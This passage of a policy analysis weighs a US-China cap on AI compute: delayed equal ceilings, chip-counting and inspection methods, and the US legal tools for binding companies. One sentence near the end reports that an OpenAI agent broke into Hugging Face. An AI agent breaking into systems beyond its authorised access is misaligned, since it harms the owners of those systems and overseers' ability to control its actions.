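The funding was less dependable. In December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Zhao and Ortolano report that some experts thought rich countries had slowed their payments once developing countries had ratified. China said in 1996 that it would meet its obligations provided it received enough money and technology. China would have a similar reason to make its compute limits conditional on chip deliveries.

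The 2016 Kigali Amendment, which covers the chemicals that replaced CFCs in many products, used the same approach. China agreed to freeze production and use by 2024 and make its first cut, of 10 percent, by 2029, according to *The Kigali Amendment’s and China’s* (2018). Developed countries had to start cutting in 2019.

### Could both countries call a delayed ceiling equal?

A compute agreement could also set the same final ceiling for both countries but let China reach it later. Suppose the ceiling is 20 million H100-equivalents, and the United States starts at 10 million and may reach the ceiling in the first year. China's limit starts at 4 million and rises by 50 percent each year. China's capacity without imported chips follows the invented figures used earlier.

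| Millions of H100-equivalents | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American limit | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Chinese limit | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Ratio of the limits | 5 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| China's capacity without imports | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Imports needed to reach the limit | 2 | 5.5 | 14 |

Beijing could call this equal because both countries would have the same right by a fixed date, and the country with more compute would stop growing first. That order fits China's position on nuclear weapons. Washington could call it equal because the same final ceiling would apply to both, and China's limit would already bind while the United States was still ahead.

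The table also shows how China could have parity in the text but not in practice. By the fifth year it would need 14 million imported H100-equivalents to use its full allowance. If Washington sold it far fewer, the United States would keep most of its lead under an equal ceiling. Matsudaira offered a similar bargain in 1934, when he asked for a limit that Japan said it would not reach. Chinese leaders might accept the principle of parity at first, but they would have good reason to complain if American export controls kept them from using their full allowance. They would need a delivery schedule as well as a date for parity, much as China needed the fund as well as the extra decade under the Montreal Protocol.

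The burden on the United States would still be large. Without a deal, its stock would pass 50 million in the second year if it grew at the recent world pace of 2.6-fold a year. A much higher final ceiling would burden American companies less, but China would take longer to reach it, and it would restrain AI development less. Delayed convergence makes an equal ceiling easier to describe as fair, but Washington would still have to want a limit on its own companies.

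The two governments could also disagree about what should be equal. The Montreal Protocol used consumption per person to decide which developing countries qualified for extra time. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if Beijing demanded equal compute per person, it could have about four times as much compute. Washington would almost certainly refuse, so negotiators would need to settle on national totals before they discussed dates.

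### Are chips too different from missiles and ships?

One objection to all these precedents is that chips are harder to count than missiles and battleships and, unlike them, have commercial uses. Counting is the smaller of these two problems. Battleships were hard to hide because they took years to build, but the SS-20 missile was mobile and designed for concealment. The INF Treaty made verification easier by banning whole types of missile, so even one found after the deadline was a violation. Under a compute cap, millions of chips would be legal, and inspectors would have to establish the total.

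A large training run is easier to find than the chips are. The 29,000 H100s needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would draw about 40 megawatts with their supporting equipment, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Smaller groups of chips could run finished models in ordinary-looking buildings, so a cap on total compute would be harder to check than a threshold that applies only to the largest training runs.

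The Montreal Protocol is a better comparison for this problem because thousands of small companies used the chemicals it banned. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since 2013, and later work traced more than half of the increase to China. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, recounts that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, bought and tested samples from Chinese suppliers. China's delegation first dismissed the group's accusations as baseless. Within months Chinese authorities had inspected 1,172 companies and found two illegal production sites, and China admitted that its monitoring was "extremely weak".

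Monitoring stations detected the CFC-11 violation because the gas spreads through the atmosphere. Hidden chips leave no comparable trace, so cheating on a compute cap could go undetected for longer than the five years it took to expose the CFC-11 emissions.

The commercial difference matters more. Governments can scrap missiles without taking a product away from anyone. CFCs were a large business, and manufacturers were producing nearly two billion pounds of them a year by the early 1970s, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol is not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010). But manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol's fund helped developing countries pay for the change. AI companies have no substitute for compute. Better algorithms let them do more with each chip, but a company with more chips can use the same algorithms and serve more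 customers.

A compute cap would hurt both countries more each year as demand for AI grew, and no fund could cheaply replace the lost capacity. A training threshold would do less commercial damage because companies could keep adding chips to run finished models.

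## Who would inspect whom?

Inspectors could start counting chips in known data centers almost immediately, but no instrument can yet reliably show what the chips are doing if the operator wants to hide it. A one-sided deal would send inspectors only to China, while mutual caps would also bring Chinese or international inspectors into American data centers, and perhaps into the labs that develop AI models. Reciprocal inspection would make an unequal cap easier for Beijing to defend, but the cap would burden China just as much.

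### What inspectors would need to know

A compute cap requires inspectors to count and locate chips, while a training threshold also requires them to find out how the chips are used. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into tracking new chips, finding undeclared ones and monitoring the rest. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute.

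A one-sided deal would require all of this in China, including a check on where the newly imported chips went. Under mutual caps, most of the counting would happen in the United States, because most of the chips are there.

### Which methods work now?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the technical readiness of 20 methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) looks for methods that could help enforce American export controls within about a year. The table draws on both papers.

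| Method | What it shows | Ready? | What the inspected side must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export and sales records | Who received the chips | Now | Business documents |
| Power data and infrared images | Where large data centers are | Now, roughly | Little |
| On-site visits | Which chips a known site holds | Now | Entry to the building |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | Within about a year | Little |
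| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips are training a model | Now, if the operator cooperates | Power and network data |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has done | After years of development | New chips |

Records are better at showing who owns chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It located just 15 percent, though it searched only for large sites. Records from Nvidia and its suppliers would not cover Huawei's chips, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

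Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Missing one site of that size would barely matter under a ceiling of 3 million H100-equivalents, but missing a hundred would cause an undercount equal to a third of the ceiling. Under a low training threshold, even one missed site could matter, since 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

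On-site visits need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample. They caution that inspectors can confirm only that the expected chips are there, so inspectors need a good record of which chips to expect.

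Inspectors could then track chips remotely by timing their replies to coded messages. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server that sent the message. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has security hardware that could support this, but Huawei's chips would need an equivalent that Washington trusted.

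Finding out what chips are doing is much harder. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, in tests where the operators cooperated. Ansari found no systematic test of such software against operators trying to mislead it. Chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely.

Engineers are also trying to check workloads from outside the chip. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes a pilot that records the traffic between chips on one rack of H200s and repeats some of the computation to check it against what the operator declared. One rack is a tiny part of a large data center, and a related device described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is still a schematic design.

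Until such devices work at scale, inspectors would depend mostly on people. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence the methods most ready to use for checking what chips are doing, though they are unsure how well these would work. An employee who reported a violation that the Chinese government had ordered would take a grave risk.

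MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, addresses the same problem by requiring operators to switch off chips when inspectors can't rule out forbidden uses. With today's instruments, that rule could idle a great many chips, most of them American.

A cap is closer to enforceable than a threshold, at least for large, declared data centers, because inspectors can count chips without seeing what runs on them.

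### The political cost of admitting inspectors

Arms control inspectors usually have legal immunity so that the host government can't arrest them for what they find. China already grants it to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but those inspectors visit other countries too. If American officials could enter Chinese data centers while Chinese officials had no such right in the United States, the arrangement would clearly resemble the extraterritorial rights of the unequal treaties.

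Washington could soften this by sending private auditors instead. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the US government accredit such auditors, mainly because the Bureau of Industry and Security is short of staff and money. No such system exists yet. Beijing might find a private auditor less provocative than an American official, but would still know that the reports went to Washington.

Under mutual caps, a chip count would reveal the size and layout of American companies' data centers, but little about their models. A check on training could reveal far more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that developers using monitored data centers submit all their training code to inspectors. American models are ahead, so Chinese inspectors would probably learn more from that code than American inspectors would learn from Chinese code. American companies might also challenge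 these inspections in court.

The two governments would have to choose who employs the inspectors. AMC, a disarmament research center at Uppsala University, contrasts the INF Treaty's American and Soviet inspectors with the OPCW's roughly 100 international civil servants (2026). *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al.) recommends bilateral oversight of AI laboratories for early agreements while governments prepare an international inspectorate. Bilateral oversight would probably be quicker, but China has far more experience of admitting international inspectors than American ones.

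### Inspecting whole laboratories

Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China could slow AI development without waiting for better instruments. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which each country's inspectors would work inside the other's leading AI companies.

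The inspectors could enter laboratories and data centers and question employees. They could also read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already keep most of these records to manage their own work. AI programs could search them and pass suspicious entries to the inspectors.

This would allow much more specific rules than a chip count. For example, governments could forbid AI systems to conduct AI research on their own, or allow further training of existing models only for purposes such as medicine. Choussat and Khoja think an illegal training run would be very hard to miss.

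Inspectors could probably detect large training runs at sites they can enter, because such runs occupy thousands of chips and leave many records. Prohibited research may be harder to detect, since a new training method may begin as a small experiment that looks much like permitted work.

To support their case, Choussat and Khoja cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads on each other's bases for more than two decades. But those inspectors could count warheads under covers that hid their design, while whole-lab inspectors would see the AI equivalent of that design.

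They answer that trade secrets already leak. Employees change companies and talk freely, and spies and hackers can get in. But a thief usually gets only part of what a company knows, and the company can try to stop him, whereas an inspector would have a right to look. If secrets leak that easily, the American lead must depend mostly on chips, which would give Washington a stronger reason not to sell them to China.

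To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would make the main chip producers hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would compare these with the declared chips, then check satellite images and electricity use. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* objected that a government would not show inspectors its classified sites, and that security agencies would resist giving up an important advantage. The reply was that a refusal would itself justify pressure, including sabotage, as it has with nuclear enrichment plants.

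That reply is not reassuring when both countries have nuclear weapons. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the bombing of its nuclear plants. The same rule would let China sabotage classified American data centers if Washington kept inspectors out.

### The American offer of 1967

The United States has volunteered for inspections before, in response to a complaint about discrimination. During the negotiations for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons objected that the IAEA would inspect their civilian nuclear industries but not those of the nuclear powers. They feared this would put their companies at a disadvantage.

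On December 2, 1967, President Johnson offered to open American nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency, except those with "direct national security significance". *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement* (Carter, 1978) quotes him as saying that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". The offer covered private companies' reactors and fuel plants as well as the government's.

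It took 13 years to carry out. The agreement entered into force on December 9, 1980, according to the State Department analysis *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. That year GAO, Congress's auditing agency, was still recording complaints that the treaty did not require nuclear powers to accept inspections.

Inspections in the nuclear powers remained rare. Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) explains that they cost money and that the IAEA learned little from them, since these countries were allowed to have nuclear weapons. In 1996 an American laboratory estimated that inspecting all the nuclear material in India, Pakistan, Israel and the five nuclear powers would take 35,000 person-days a year. The IAEA was then using 8,200 for its work worldwide.

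Washington could make a similar offer in a one-sided deal, letting Chinese inspectors count the chips in American commercial data centers even though the United States had accepted no limit. The visits would be mostly symbolic, as they were under Johnson's offer, and American companies would ask why they had to accept them. Under mutual caps, the inspectors would be checking whether the United States was keeping to its own limit.

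### China's record of admitting inspectors

China is used to OPCW inspectors in commercial plants. It had received a total of 710 OPCW inspections by March 2025, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In a 2025 statement to the OPCW, China also said that it paid more than 20 percent of the organization's budget. In a 2026 statement, it asked for stronger monitoring of Japan's work to destroy the chemical weapons Japanese forces abandoned in China.

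Beijing has been more guarded about nuclear plants. Until 1985, when it offered to open some civilian ones to the IAEA, it was the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers with none under inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. In 2002 it became the first of the five to bring into force an additional agreement on inspections, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says. But Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, says China's version does not provide for the extra visits that the American, British and French versions allow.

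China has also accepted inspections as a condition of buying foreign technology. Arms Control Wonk reports that China bought uranium enrichment plants from Russia, and that the IAEA inspects one of them because Russia required it in the supply contract. Chip relief could come with a similar condition, under which inspectors would visit only the data centers that held imported American chips and confirm that the chips were still there. Beijing would probably accept these inspections more readily than a national count, but they would not verify a cap, because China could add any number of Huawei chips elsewhere.

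In these cases, China has admitted inspectors either under rules that bound many countries or to plants that it chose itself or bought from abroad. It has not let anyone count its nuclear warheads. A cap on all Chinese compute would include chips that the military uses, so inspectors would need much more access than China has given in these cases.

### Could reciprocal inspection make unequal caps acceptable?

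Reciprocal inspection would remove one of the deal's most obvious resemblances to the unequal treaties. Xi could tell the public that Chinese inspectors were working in Virginia and Texas on the same terms as Americans in Inner Mongolia. Beijing would also get a reliable count of American chips and early warning of a rapid buildup.

Some unequal caps would still require each country to inspect the other. Under a fixed 5-to-1 ratio, every 1 million H100-equivalents that the United States failed to declare would reduce China's allowance by 200,000. China could not safely accept that cap without counting American chips, which its inspectors could do without reading any company's code.

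Military data centers are a harder problem. If Washington excluded its own from inspection, as Johnson excluded military nuclear sites, Beijing would demand the same exemption. Inspectors could still estimate how many chips the closed sites held by subtracting the chips they had counted from the number the country had made or imported. If records showed 3 million in China and inspectors found 2.7 million, up to 300,000 could be in closed sites. But the number of smuggled chips alone is uncertain by about a million, so the estimate would be too rough to enforce a tight cap. The estimate would improve as older chips wore out and tracked ones replaced them.

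Reciprocal inspection is therefore worth offering with an unequal cap, especially if inspectors only count chips. It would answer the complaint that foreigners were policing only China, but it would not restore any of the computing power China had given up. Many countries without nuclear weapons still want more inspections in the nuclear powers, but Arms Control Wonk observed in 2013 that most of them care far more about disarmament. Beijing would probably also care more about the ratio than about who visits its data centers.

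## What legal instrument could bind American companies' compute?

A president could carry out a one-sided deal under existing powers, but he would almost certainly need a new law to cap American companies' compute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch decide which chips China may buy, unless Congress passes a law to stop it. For a one-sided deal, the president would mainly have to approve licenses and find money for inspectors. Under mutual caps, he would also have to stop companies such as Microsoft from adding chips in Texas, and no existing law clearly lets him do that.

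### Four kinds of agreement

The Constitution describes only one way to make a binding agreement with another country, which is a treaty negotiated by the president and approved by two-thirds of the senators voting. Presidents also use three other forms. Congress can approve a congressional-executive agreement by passing an ordinary law, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. A president can make a sole executive agreement on his own authority. He can also make a political commitment, as Obama did with Iran, which doesn't bind the country under international law.

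| Form | Votes needed in Congress | Effect on American companies | How a later president could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators voting | Usually none until Congress passes a law | By giving notice, in practice without asking the Senate |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Direct, if the law sets out their duties | By giving notice, though the law would remain |
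| Sole executive agreement | None | Only what existing law allows | By giving notice |
| Political commitment | None | Only what existing law allows | At once |

A treaty needs 67 Senate votes if all 100 senators vote. A congressional-executive agreement usually needs 60, and the House must approve it too. But a treaty that capped compute would probably also require a separate law, whereas Congress could approve a congressional-executive agreement and make the cap binding on companies in one bill.

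No form of agreement would reliably stop a later president from withdrawing. Presidents withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties without a Senate vote, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether they needed one. Scholars disagree about whether a president may withdraw from a congressional-executive agreement without Congress's approval. But a president can't repeal a law, so if Congress wrote the cap into a statute, companies would have to obey it even after the president left the agreement, unless the statute let the president end their obligations too.

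Sole executive agreements have occasionally changed companies' rights. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the deal that had freed American hostages in Iran, even though the deal ended American companies' lawsuits against Iran and sent their claims to an international tribunal. The justices relied partly on a long history of presidents settling such claims while Congress went along. Presidents have no similar history of capping an industry. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

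### The nuclear pledges of 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union once cut their nuclear forces substantially without signing anything. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. By contrast, the START treaty, which the two men had signed that July, took nine years to negotiate.

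Bush was in a hurry because the Soviet Union was breaking up and he feared for the security of its weapons. The pledges did not provide for inspections, and Washington later accused Russia of keeping some weapons it had promised to eliminate.

Trump and Xi could make parallel pledges about compute, as George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev did about tactical nuclear weapons in 1991. Xi could probably make Chinese companies comply, since Beijing already tells them how many Nvidia chips they may buy. Bush could carry out his pledge because he commanded the forces that held the American weapons, but private companies own most American AI chips. A president could freeze the Pentagon's own chip purchases or refuse to let companies build data centers on federal land, but the companies could still build elsewhere.

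### Does compute count as an armament?

A 1961 law might also prevent a president from accepting an American cap on his own. Section 2573 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code bars any action under any act of Congress that would oblige the country to cut or cap its armed forces or the "armaments of the United States" if the effect would be "militarily significant". It makes exceptions for treaties and for limits that Congress authorizes in a further law. President Nixon used the second exception in 1972, when both houses approved the SALT I interim agreement on missile launchers.

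Chips probably don't count as armaments. Although the U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* defines arms control broadly, as covering "armaments of all kinds", section 2576 lists "armaments" and "technology with potential military application" separately, which suggests that Congress saw them as different things. The limit would also have to apply to armaments "of the United States", and most of the chips belong to companies. In 1994 Congress also narrowed the section, which until then had covered any limit on armaments, however minor.

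The argument would be stronger against a cap that included military data centers, because such a cap could restrict how the armed forces used AI. Since 2022, American officials have also justified the chip controls by citing the military uses of advanced computing, and a company challenging a cap in court could quote those statements.

A president might try to avoid section 2573, which mentions only actions under acts of Congress, by relying on his constitutional powers alone. That would help him sign an agreement but not enforce it, because he would need an act of Congress to restrict companies. A political commitment would probably fall outside the section because it creates no legal obligation. A one-sided deal, in which the United States accepts no limit, would probably fall outside it too.

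### Why a treaty would still need a law

In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans on death row by failing to tell them they could contact their consulate. It ordered American courts to review their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused to reopen the case of one of the men, José Medellín. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three, and Texas executed Medellín that August. The justices held that the United States had an international duty to obey the 2004 ruling, but that Congress had never turned that duty into domestic law and the president could not do so by himself.

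A compute treaty would very likely face the same problem. The Senate can approve a treaty that takes effect in American courts without further legislation, but lawyers generally agree that a treaty alone can't create crimes or spend public money. A compute cap would need penalties and inspectors, so the House would have to vote on it too.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which also applies to private industry, shows how long such legislation can take. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, and Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act 18 months later. International inspectors did not visit American commercial plants until 2000. An 18-month delay would matter more for compute, because at the recent pace of 2.6-fold growth a year, the world's AI computing power would roughly quadruple before the American law passed.

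The act makes it a crime for anyone in the United States to make or use chemical weapons. It also requires companies to report on certain chemicals and sets rules for inspections. Officials must first ask a plant's owner for consent and, if the owner refuses, get a warrant from a judge. To get a warrant for a routine inspection, they need only show that they chose the plant under a reasonable plan. If another country has accused the plant of a violation, they need probable cause, the same standard as in a criminal search.

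Congress also let companies sue the United States if an international inspector leaks their trade secrets, and let the president refuse an inspection that he thinks would threaten national security. A compute law could copy most of these rules, but including the right to refuse inspections would be dangerous, since Beijing would demand the same right and could use it to hide chips.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) limits how broadly officials can read such a law. Bond had used toxic chemicals to target a woman who was having a child with Bond's husband, causing a minor burn on the woman's thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons act, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Bond. Most of the justices said that Congress had not clearly intended the act to cover a local assault. Three others would have restricted what Congress can do to carry out a treaty.

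The ruling would not protect Microsoft or Google, because Congress can regulate their data centers as interstate commerce without relying on a treaty. It matters more for small owners, such as university laboratories and hobbyists. If Congress wanted to enforce a limit as low as the 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft, the statute should say explicitly that it covers them, because a court might otherwise read it as excluding them.

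### Could the president use existing laws?

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a paper by the research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examines whether the government could use existing powers to license AI hardware and the training of advanced models. It concludes that these powers could not support a complete licensing system, though it considers some of them useful for parts of one.

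The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president broad control over industry for national defense. Title I lets him allocate materials, services and facilities, and make companies fill government orders before others. LawAI suggests that officials could in theory allocate chips only to companies that met licensing requirements, or order noncompliant companies to put other work first. It says this would be more aggressive than any past use of the law, and notes that no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

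The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to capping compute. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defense, and that he can't meet defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. These conditions let the military obtain materials it is short of, whereas a cap would create a shortage for companies even if the military had plenty of chips. The president could argue that Chinese restraint made the country safer, but the definition of national defense quoted by the Mercatus Center lists programs such as military production, homeland security and stockpiling, and doesn't mention arms control.

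Earlier this year the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic offer its AI for unrestricted military use. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer at Vanderbilt University, said the government had never used it to dictate a company's terms of service, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Courts might also be skeptical of using it to shrink an industry. LawAI rejects the argument that the act covers production but not restriction, but it was defending a rule that only required AI companies to report to the government.

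That reporting power is probably the most useful part of the act for a compute deal. President Biden used it in 2023 to demand information about large AI models and their safety tests, but Trump later repealed the order. A president could use the same power to make companies declare how many chips they have. This would give the US government a national count without a new law, but it would not let Chinese inspectors check that count.

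The act is also a weak legal basis for a cap that must last for years. Most of its powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. Congress extended them in a stopgap law whose funding runs out on December 11, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*. A pending House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would renew the act until 2031 but require a declared emergency or disaster before the president could use Title I. It would also limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

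Export-control law has already forced an American company to switch off two of its models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave the company about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days.

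Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license. According to Just Security, the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It is less clear whether such letters can cover the use of a model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority "plausible", while the Harvard Law Review asked whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets a reply.

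Even a broad answer would not let the president cap compute, because a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff for American customers exports nothing. Officials could threaten to cut off a company's foreign users and staff unless it agreed to stop buying chips, and such threats can work. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now controls model releases without explicit authority from Congress. But a limit based on threats would give Beijing little assurance, because a president could drop it as quickly as Commerce dropped its order.

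Once a president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Trump used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. Some justices in the majority added that a president needs clear authority from Congress for measures of such economic importance.

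The ruling makes the emergency act a poor basis for capping American companies' compute, though the act is better suited to blocking Chinese purchases. A president could point to American data centers' foreign investors or customers to show a foreign interest. He could also argue that a cap prohibits the use of property, which the act expressly allows, rather than taxing it. But many data centers have only a slight foreign connection, and a cap would plainly be economically important because it would limit the country's largest investment boom.

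### Could the companies agree to a cap themselves?

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised four layers of checks on their models: technical controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding".

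None of the four layers limits how many chips a company may own or how large a model it may train. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, so each company could choose a check that suited it. Microsoft and Amazon, which both run enormous numbers of AI chips, did not sign. A compute accord with the same six members could fail even if all of them complied, because companies outside it could buy the chips the members gave up.

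Antitrust law would give companies another reason to hesitate, because competitors who agree to limit their capacity risk breaking it. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could solve this problem, because it protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved for national defense. LawAI suggests that AI companies could use it to pause or pace larger training runs. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that Trump recently used the section, though to help weapons makers increase production. Section 708 is also one of the few parts of the act that don't expire.

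A president could set up mutual caps without a vote in Congress by making a political commitment to Xi and getting voluntary promises from American companies. This might work for a short freeze while Congress considered a law. Over several years, a company losing customers to a rival would be tempted to withdraw, and the government would have no legal power to stop it or inspect its data centers.

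### Property and searches

Companies would probably challenge a compute law under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. How much the government owed would depend on the kind of cap. If the law forced companies to hand over chips, the government would almost certainly owe them compensation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the government had to pay raisin growers for crops it had made them set aside, even though it did so to support raisin prices.

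If an equal ceiling made American companies surrender 5 million H100-equivalents, as in the earlier example, replacing them would cost about $155 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. Used chips are worth less, and the companies could recover some of their money by selling them to China as part of the deal.

The government might owe no compensation if the law let companies keep their chips but forbade them to run more than a set number. Courts judge such restrictions case by case, considering how much the owner loses, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what the government is trying to do. The Supreme Court has also warned owners of commercial goods that new regulation may make their property worthless. A freeze would be even easier to defend, because companies could keep using everything they already had. They would lose money on half-built data centers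 and canceled orders, but the government rarely has to compensate such losses.

The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches protect businesses as well as homes. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if an employer refused to let them in. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but by 2015 it had recognized only four, including gun dealing and mining. An AI company could therefore insist on a warrant unless courts added AI to the list.

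Warrants are practical for counting chips, since an official can describe the building and what the inspectors will do there. They are poorly suited to the whole-lab inspection that Choussat and Khoja propose, in which foreign inspectors would read a company's messages and code every day. Congress could make consent to inspection a condition of receiving a share of the national cap. Companies might argue that this condition forces them to give up a constitutional right. They could also demand payment for leaked secrets, because the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984.

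### What a compute-cap law would have to contain

Two bills before Congress contain some of the necessary provisions, but neither would cap compute. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials could make the company reduce the system's computing power, then check compliance through audits and on-site inspections. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend AI development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Both powers are for emergencies, but a cap must apply at all times, even to companies that have done nothing dangerous.

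| Part of the law | What Congress would have to decide | Possible model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which chips and owners count | None that fits well |
| Allocation | How to divide the national cap among companies | 2020 law on refrigerant chemicals |
| Adjustment | Who may change the limits, and by how much | The same law |
| Reporting | What companies declare about chips and large training runs | Defense Production Act |
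| Inspection | Who may enter, and with what kind of warrant | Chemical weapons act |
| Enforcement | Fines, and power to switch off chips | AI Kill Switch Act |
| Compensation | Who pays for surrendered chips and leaked secrets | Chemical weapons act, for secrets |
| Government computing | Whether military data centers count | None that fits well |
| Exit | When the American limits end | None that fits well |

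The Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, that sum buys about 1.7 million chip-days, or nearly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the price halved, $100 million would buy twice as many operations, so the law would cover fewer models of a given size at a time when a treaty might need to cover more. A compute law should therefore set its thresholds in FLOP and H100-equivalents, as the agreement would.

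The bill also exempts companies whose system earned them less than $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill would cover only systems a company offers to others, while the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on an unreleased model. A training threshold has to apply before a system is offered as a product or earns any revenue.

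Congress would find it harder to decide how to divide the cap. In December 2020 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to cut hydrofluorocarbons, the refrigerants covered by the Kigali Amendment, by 85 percent over 15 years. The agency gives companies tradable allowances based largely on their past production and imports. If Congress did the same with compute, Google and Microsoft would get large shares and new companies would have to buy theirs. Congress could instead auction the shares and use the money to compensate companies for surrendered chips, but the richest companies might then buy most of the shares. Congress would also have to decide which company is responsible for complying with each limit, because AI developers rent many of their chips. The owner could be responsible for the number of chips and the developer for the size of each training run.

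The refrigerant law also shows that Congress can act before the Senate approves a treaty. Congress passed the law almost two years before the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022. Doing the same with compute would avoid the delay that followed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Congress could make the limits take effect only when China's did.

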